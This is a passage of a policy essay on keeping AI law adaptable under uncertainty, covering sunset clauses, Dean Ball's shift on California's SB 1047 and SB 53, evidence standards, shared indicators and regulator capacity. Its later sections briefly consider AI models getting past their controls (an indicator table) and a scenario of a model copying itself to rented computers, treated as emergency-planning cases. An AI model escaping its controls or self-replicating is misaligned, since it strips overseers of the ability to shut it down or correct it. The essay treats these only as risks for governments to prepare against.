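A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. When these clauses fail, it is usually because renewal has become routine. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let American investigators demand business records, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it. The government used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which many members of Congress did not know when they voted on the extensions. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked details of it. The EU AI Act goes further and makes one renewal automatic. The European Commission can update parts of the law for five years, and this power then continues unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

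A sunset clause can also end a useful law by accident. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a deadlock over the federal budget. Congress took six weeks to revive it.

Under a scheduled review, the law stays in force while officials check whether it works, but nobody has to act on their findings. In 1996 the EU created a special property right for databases to encourage companies to make more of them. The Commission's review in 2005 found no proven effect on production, but publishers said the right was vital to their business, and the EU kept it. A second review in 2018 again found no proven effect. Reviews can also come too late. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 schedules its first full review for 2029 and another every four years after that. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about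 4,000-fold between reviews.

Delegated updating lets an agency change a technical definition without a new law, but the agency may neglect to do so. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. The Treasury could have raised the threshold but had not by 2024, when the original $10,000 was equivalent to more than $70,000 after inflation. Banks therefore report many transactions that would once have been too small, in real terms, to report. Legislators may also refuse to delegate. According to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), SB 53's drafters removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. A state department now only recommends changes to the legislature.

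Officials can also choose indicators in advance and promise to reconsider a policy when one reaches a set level. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment fell almost to 7% within six months while the economy still seemed weak, so the Bank switched to a wider set of measures. It was probably right to switch, but people who had planned around the 7% figure learned not to rely on it.

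If Congress can't agree on what to do with a rule, a sunset clause ends it, as most sceptics of superintelligence would prefer, while a scheduled review leaves it in place, as most believers would prefer. A compromise is to let the expensive duties expire and keep the cheap ones, such as incident reporting, that provide evidence for the next decision.

### Dean Ball's change of mind

Dean Ball, who later wrote the transparency proposal with Kokotajlo, chose an indicator for himself. In August 2024 he debated California's SB 1047 with Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had co-sponsored it, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Legislators had softened the bill by then. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would mainly have had to publish safety plans, hire auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

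Ball thought the bill had improved but still opposed it. He saw regulating AI models, rather than what people do with them, as a radical break from how America treats software. He wanted much more evidence that AI would advance dramatically over the next five to ten years before accepting such a break. He also feared that an ambitious prosecutor would bring a weak case and that one judge's poor ruling would set the national standard.

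A year later, in *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball described what changed his mind. During the fight over SB 1047, he had argued that the risk of near-term catastrophe did not justify a new law because models were not good enough at "system 2 reasoning", the ability to reflect, catch mistakes and backtrack. He had publicly committed to changing his position if models acquired that ability. He immediately suspected that o1 was the breakthrough he had described, and after a few weeks of testing he decided that it was. In 2025 he supported SB 53.

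Ball's first reaction to o1 was less clear-cut. In Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien*, written a week after the release, he praised the models' reasoning but did not mention his commitment. He mainly concluded that compute thresholds would fail, because o1-mini seemed far too small to cross any of them. He still advised governments to regulate people's conduct instead of models. This fits his later account that he needed a few weeks to decide. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball told the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was a good idea.

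Both the evidence and the bill had changed. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure and lacks SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, so a sceptic could have preferred it without learning anything new about AI. Ball was also the only judge of whether o1 met his test, which had no numerical threshold. But he named a capability in advance, accepted that it had arrived and moved towards a position he had argued against, which few people in the debate have done. His later judgements need more caution because he now leads a team on AI policy and internal governance at OpenAI (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)).

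The timing shows the risk of waiting. OpenAI released o1-preview 17 days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Ball took a few weeks to make up his mind. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

### Path dependence and the cost of waiting

Ball is willing to act on uncertain forecasts in his own life, but wants more confidence before recommending a policy that could affect millions of people. In September 2025 he guessed that sometime between 2029 and 2035 developers would first build AI that could learn from experience and act independently over long periods. He did not think this guess justified costly rules. He preferred measures that would be useful given what current models can do, whatever came later, and he helped write the White House's AI Action Plan as a collection of such measures. Critics called the plan a "no regrets" document that avoided hard trade-offs. Ball replied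 that a no-regrets approach was exactly right for now.

His main reason is path dependence, which means that early choices limit later ones. A law preserves the assumptions of the people who wrote it, and companies, agencies and courts then build on them. Ball's example is SB 1047's compute threshold, which he thinks was out of date before Newsom vetoed the bill. The example is a little unfair, because the final bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, although not the $100 million threshold. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball said he feared that regulation would lock in a "suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the future it was meant to prevent.

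However, doing nothing also creates path dependence. Ball predicts that AI politics will become cruder and more populist. A reader of his essay replied that a government that waits until it knows the right policy may then be unable to pass it. Calvin had similarly warned in the 2024 debate that if officials wait for a frightening capability, a few national security staff may write the rules in private, without the year of public criticism that improved SB 1047. Ball agreed that this was the major trade-off of his approach.

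The speakers also drew different lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic. Steve Newman, who was starting a project to improve public debate about AI, pointed out that governments had grown tired of the subject and neglected nasal vaccines and better monitoring for the next outbreak. Ball replied that America had transformed its economic policy almost overnight. Both are true, and together they suggest that a government may respond quickly to a disaster and still prepare badly for the next one. Calvin compared AI to a new virus that might fizzle out, where shutting down society would do too much harm but starting work on a vaccine would make sense.

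The two sides could agree on the chance that a delay will lose the political opportunity to act and still disagree about whether to wait, because they expect a rule to prevent different amounts of harm. Suppose that waiting a year for better information would avoid $1 billion in costs from badly designed rules, and that the right rule would prevent $20 billion of expected harm. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing the opportunity is below 5%. A sceptic who expects the rule to prevent only $2 billion of harm should wait unless that chance is above 50%.

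In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht thinks detailed rules for superintelligence will become politically possible only after companies have widely deployed human-level AI. By then, job losses, international rivalry and overwhelmed institutions may have made good decisions much harder. Leicht therefore recommends preparing for labour disruption and helping officials understand AI now, which people sceptical of superintelligence also have reason to support. But this plan assumes a gap of some years between human-level AI and superintelligence. In the *AI 2027* scenario the gap is only months, so a government that had built expertise but written no rules might not have time to use that expertise.

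### How much evidence a policy needs

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence about AI's risks and which remedies work. They also wanted governments to help produce that evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring more transparency, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry that people use such arguments to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s by calling for more evidence. A high standard of proof also favours risks that are easy to measure, such as biased hiring decisions, over losses of control that have not happened yet. AI companies control much of the relevant data and fund much of the research, so a lack of evidence may partly reflect what they have chosen not to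 study or publish. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to find out about the risks, and they list 15 goals that would help, several of which resemble the measures in *Science*.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since both support rules that produce evidence. It is harder to decide whether to impose a burdensome restriction while the evidence is still missing. Evidence-based policy could become an excuse for permanent delay if companies can prevent the evidence from appearing, but treating every gap as a sign of danger would justify almost any restriction. A legislature could reduce both problems by linking the standard of proof to access. The government would need strong evidence to restrict a company if independent researchers had tested its models and found no evidence of danger, but weaker evidence would be enough if the company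 had refused to allow the tests.

### Indicators both sides could accept

After finding common ground in 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* side promised to work on metrics that would help show which view was right. They do not appear to have published a joint set by early December 2026. The task is hard, since even one of the best questions in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues would barely have narrowed the gap between skeptics and concerned participants. But an indicator can be good enough for policy without changing anyone's forecast of extinction, as long as it shows both sides that a particular response has become worthwhile.

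The Federation of American Scientists recommends tracking how far AI is automating AI research. Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed measures for this, including how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget it spends on computing rather than staff. A shared set of measures would also need to cover AI's use in ordinary organisations, which matters more to people who see AI as a normal technology.

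| Indicator | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that runs without human direction | Whether a feedback loop is starting | Companies may define "direction" differently |
| Long, messy jobs that AI finishes reliably in real workplaces | Whether practical bottlenecks are disappearing | Companies may publish only their successes |
| Time hospitals and public agencies take to adopt a proven AI tool | Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies | A law or a budget cut can change the pace |
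| Number of times a model gets past its controls | Whether control is getting harder | Better monitoring finds more cases |

Someone independent has to keep collecting the data. Mengesha warns that without steady funding and skilled staff, live indicators turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests five questions to bring out the assumptions behind a proposal. The table applies them to the waiting period in Amodei's plan, which would delay using a much stronger model to build the next one.

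| Question | Possible answer for the waiting period |
|---|---|
| Who or what is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or AI itself? | AI systems doing research, and the companies that run them |
| What arguments, evidence and historical comparisons does the proposal rely on? | Signs of faster research at Anthropic, and the argument that progress could feed on itself |
| Which risk or opportunity does it focus on? | Models improving faster than people can check them |
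| What evidence would support or challenge the existence of that risk? | Whether new models greatly speed up research at several companies |
| Will the evidence arrive in time to change course, and could anyone speed it up? | Perhaps not, since METR's assessment of one company took 11 weeks, but permanent evaluators could work faster |

The last question is the most useful, because it separates disputes that research can settle in time from those a government must decide without it. A sceptic and a believer could give the same answers to all five questions and still support different policies, because none of the questions covers how much risk is acceptable.

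### Filing response plans in advance

Good indicators are little use if nobody knows what to do when one reaches its threshold. A registry Mengesha proposed in March 2026 would make organisations decide this beforehand. An independent panel with rotating members would write a set of emergency scenarios. Each participating company or agency would file a dated plan stating what would make it act, what it would do, and what money and staff it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and organise drills.

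Suppose the scenario is a model that has copied itself to rented computers. The developer might be relying on the cloud provider to shut those computers down, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. The registry would reveal the conflict in time to resolve it. It would also record what each organisation had said it would do, making it harder for a company to reinterpret its threshold later.

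Companies might prefer to stay vague, so Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. The authority could keep sensitive plans confidential. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out, that officials might feel safer than they are, and that companies or agencies might capture the panel that chooses the scenarios. Drills would expose some empty plans. A small voluntary version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Sceptics could support it if the scenarios included ordinary disasters, such as a faulty update that disables hospitals.

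### Whether regulators can keep up

European experts surveyed in 2024 think the durability of AI law depends more on the people who enforce it than on clever drafting. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them rather than produce a single forecast. Of the 203 specialists invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so the panel had 29 members. The first round covered broad risks and gaps in the law, and the second covered specific policies.

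Eighteen people rated the importance of measures to keep the EU AI Act effective as technology changed. Fifteen considered it important to give the AI Office and national authorities enough resources, and 12 of them rated this very important. Fourteen considered it important to update the law through delegated and implementing acts. Support was lower for two measures the EU has relied on to make its laws last. Eleven people considered a technology-neutral definition of AI important, and nine said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision.

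These are opinions from a small panel, not measurements of which laws lasted. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, and policymakers may favour larger budgets for regulators. But research on European telecommunications law supports the panel's views. Ojanen and colleagues cite a study by Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, which found that the rules had adapted to new technology but that legislators had become less committed to applying them flexibly. Several panellists also criticised the Commission for enforcing its data protection law weakly and barely amending it.

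The AI Act may face the same problem. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to simplify its digital laws. Ojanen and colleagues fear these changes could remove some of the tools regulators need, and they attribute the proposal to pressure from international competition, not to new evidence that AI is safe. A government can revise a law for economic reasons, but it should say so, because otherwise the public may think the change reflects new evidence about risk.

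When forecasts about superintelligence conflict, funding for regulators is easier to justify than most detailed rules, because a capable agency can drop useless requirements as well as notice new dangers. Sceptics might still fear that the agency will look for reasons to expand, so legislators could require it to report each year on which rules it should remove.

### Who decides that the evidence has changed

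Whoever declares that the evidence has changed can effectively change the law. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of outside experts on fine particles. In 2020 it left the annual limit for these particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In 2024, under a different president, it lowered the limit to nine. Some new studies had appeared by then, but much of the evidence was the same.

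AI companies usually see new evidence first, but they have a financial interest in how it is interpreted. Legislators have the authority to revise policy but may take years. An agency can move faster, but in 2024 American courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so Congress would have to state exactly what an AI regulator may change.

One solution is to separate judging the facts from choosing the response. Legislators would decide in advance which indicator matters, what level it must reach and what happens then. An independent technical panel would decide only whether the indicator had reached that level. Sceptics and believers could each nominate some of the members, and the panel would publish dissenting opinions along with its decision. To prevent a later government from quietly disbanding the panel, the law could fix its members' terms and guarantee its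 budget.

The losing side also needs a way to challenge the decision. Under the EU AI Act, a company whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but a campaign group that thinks the office has missed one has no equivalent right. A fairer law would let both companies and public groups submit new evidence, require a reasoned answer within perhaps 90 days, and allow an appeal to a court if the agency ignored the evidence. Requiring the evidence to be new would prevent the losing side from repeating the same challenge.

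The agency's decision would normally stay in force during an appeal. But if the decision allowed something irreversible, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the developer should wait until the appeal ended. A strict deadline would keep opponents from using appeals to block a release indefinitely.

An appeal is of little use if the losing side can't see the evidence. When an agency relies on secret material, such as the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted, it could let each side choose an expert with security clearance to examine the material and say publicly whether it supports the decision.
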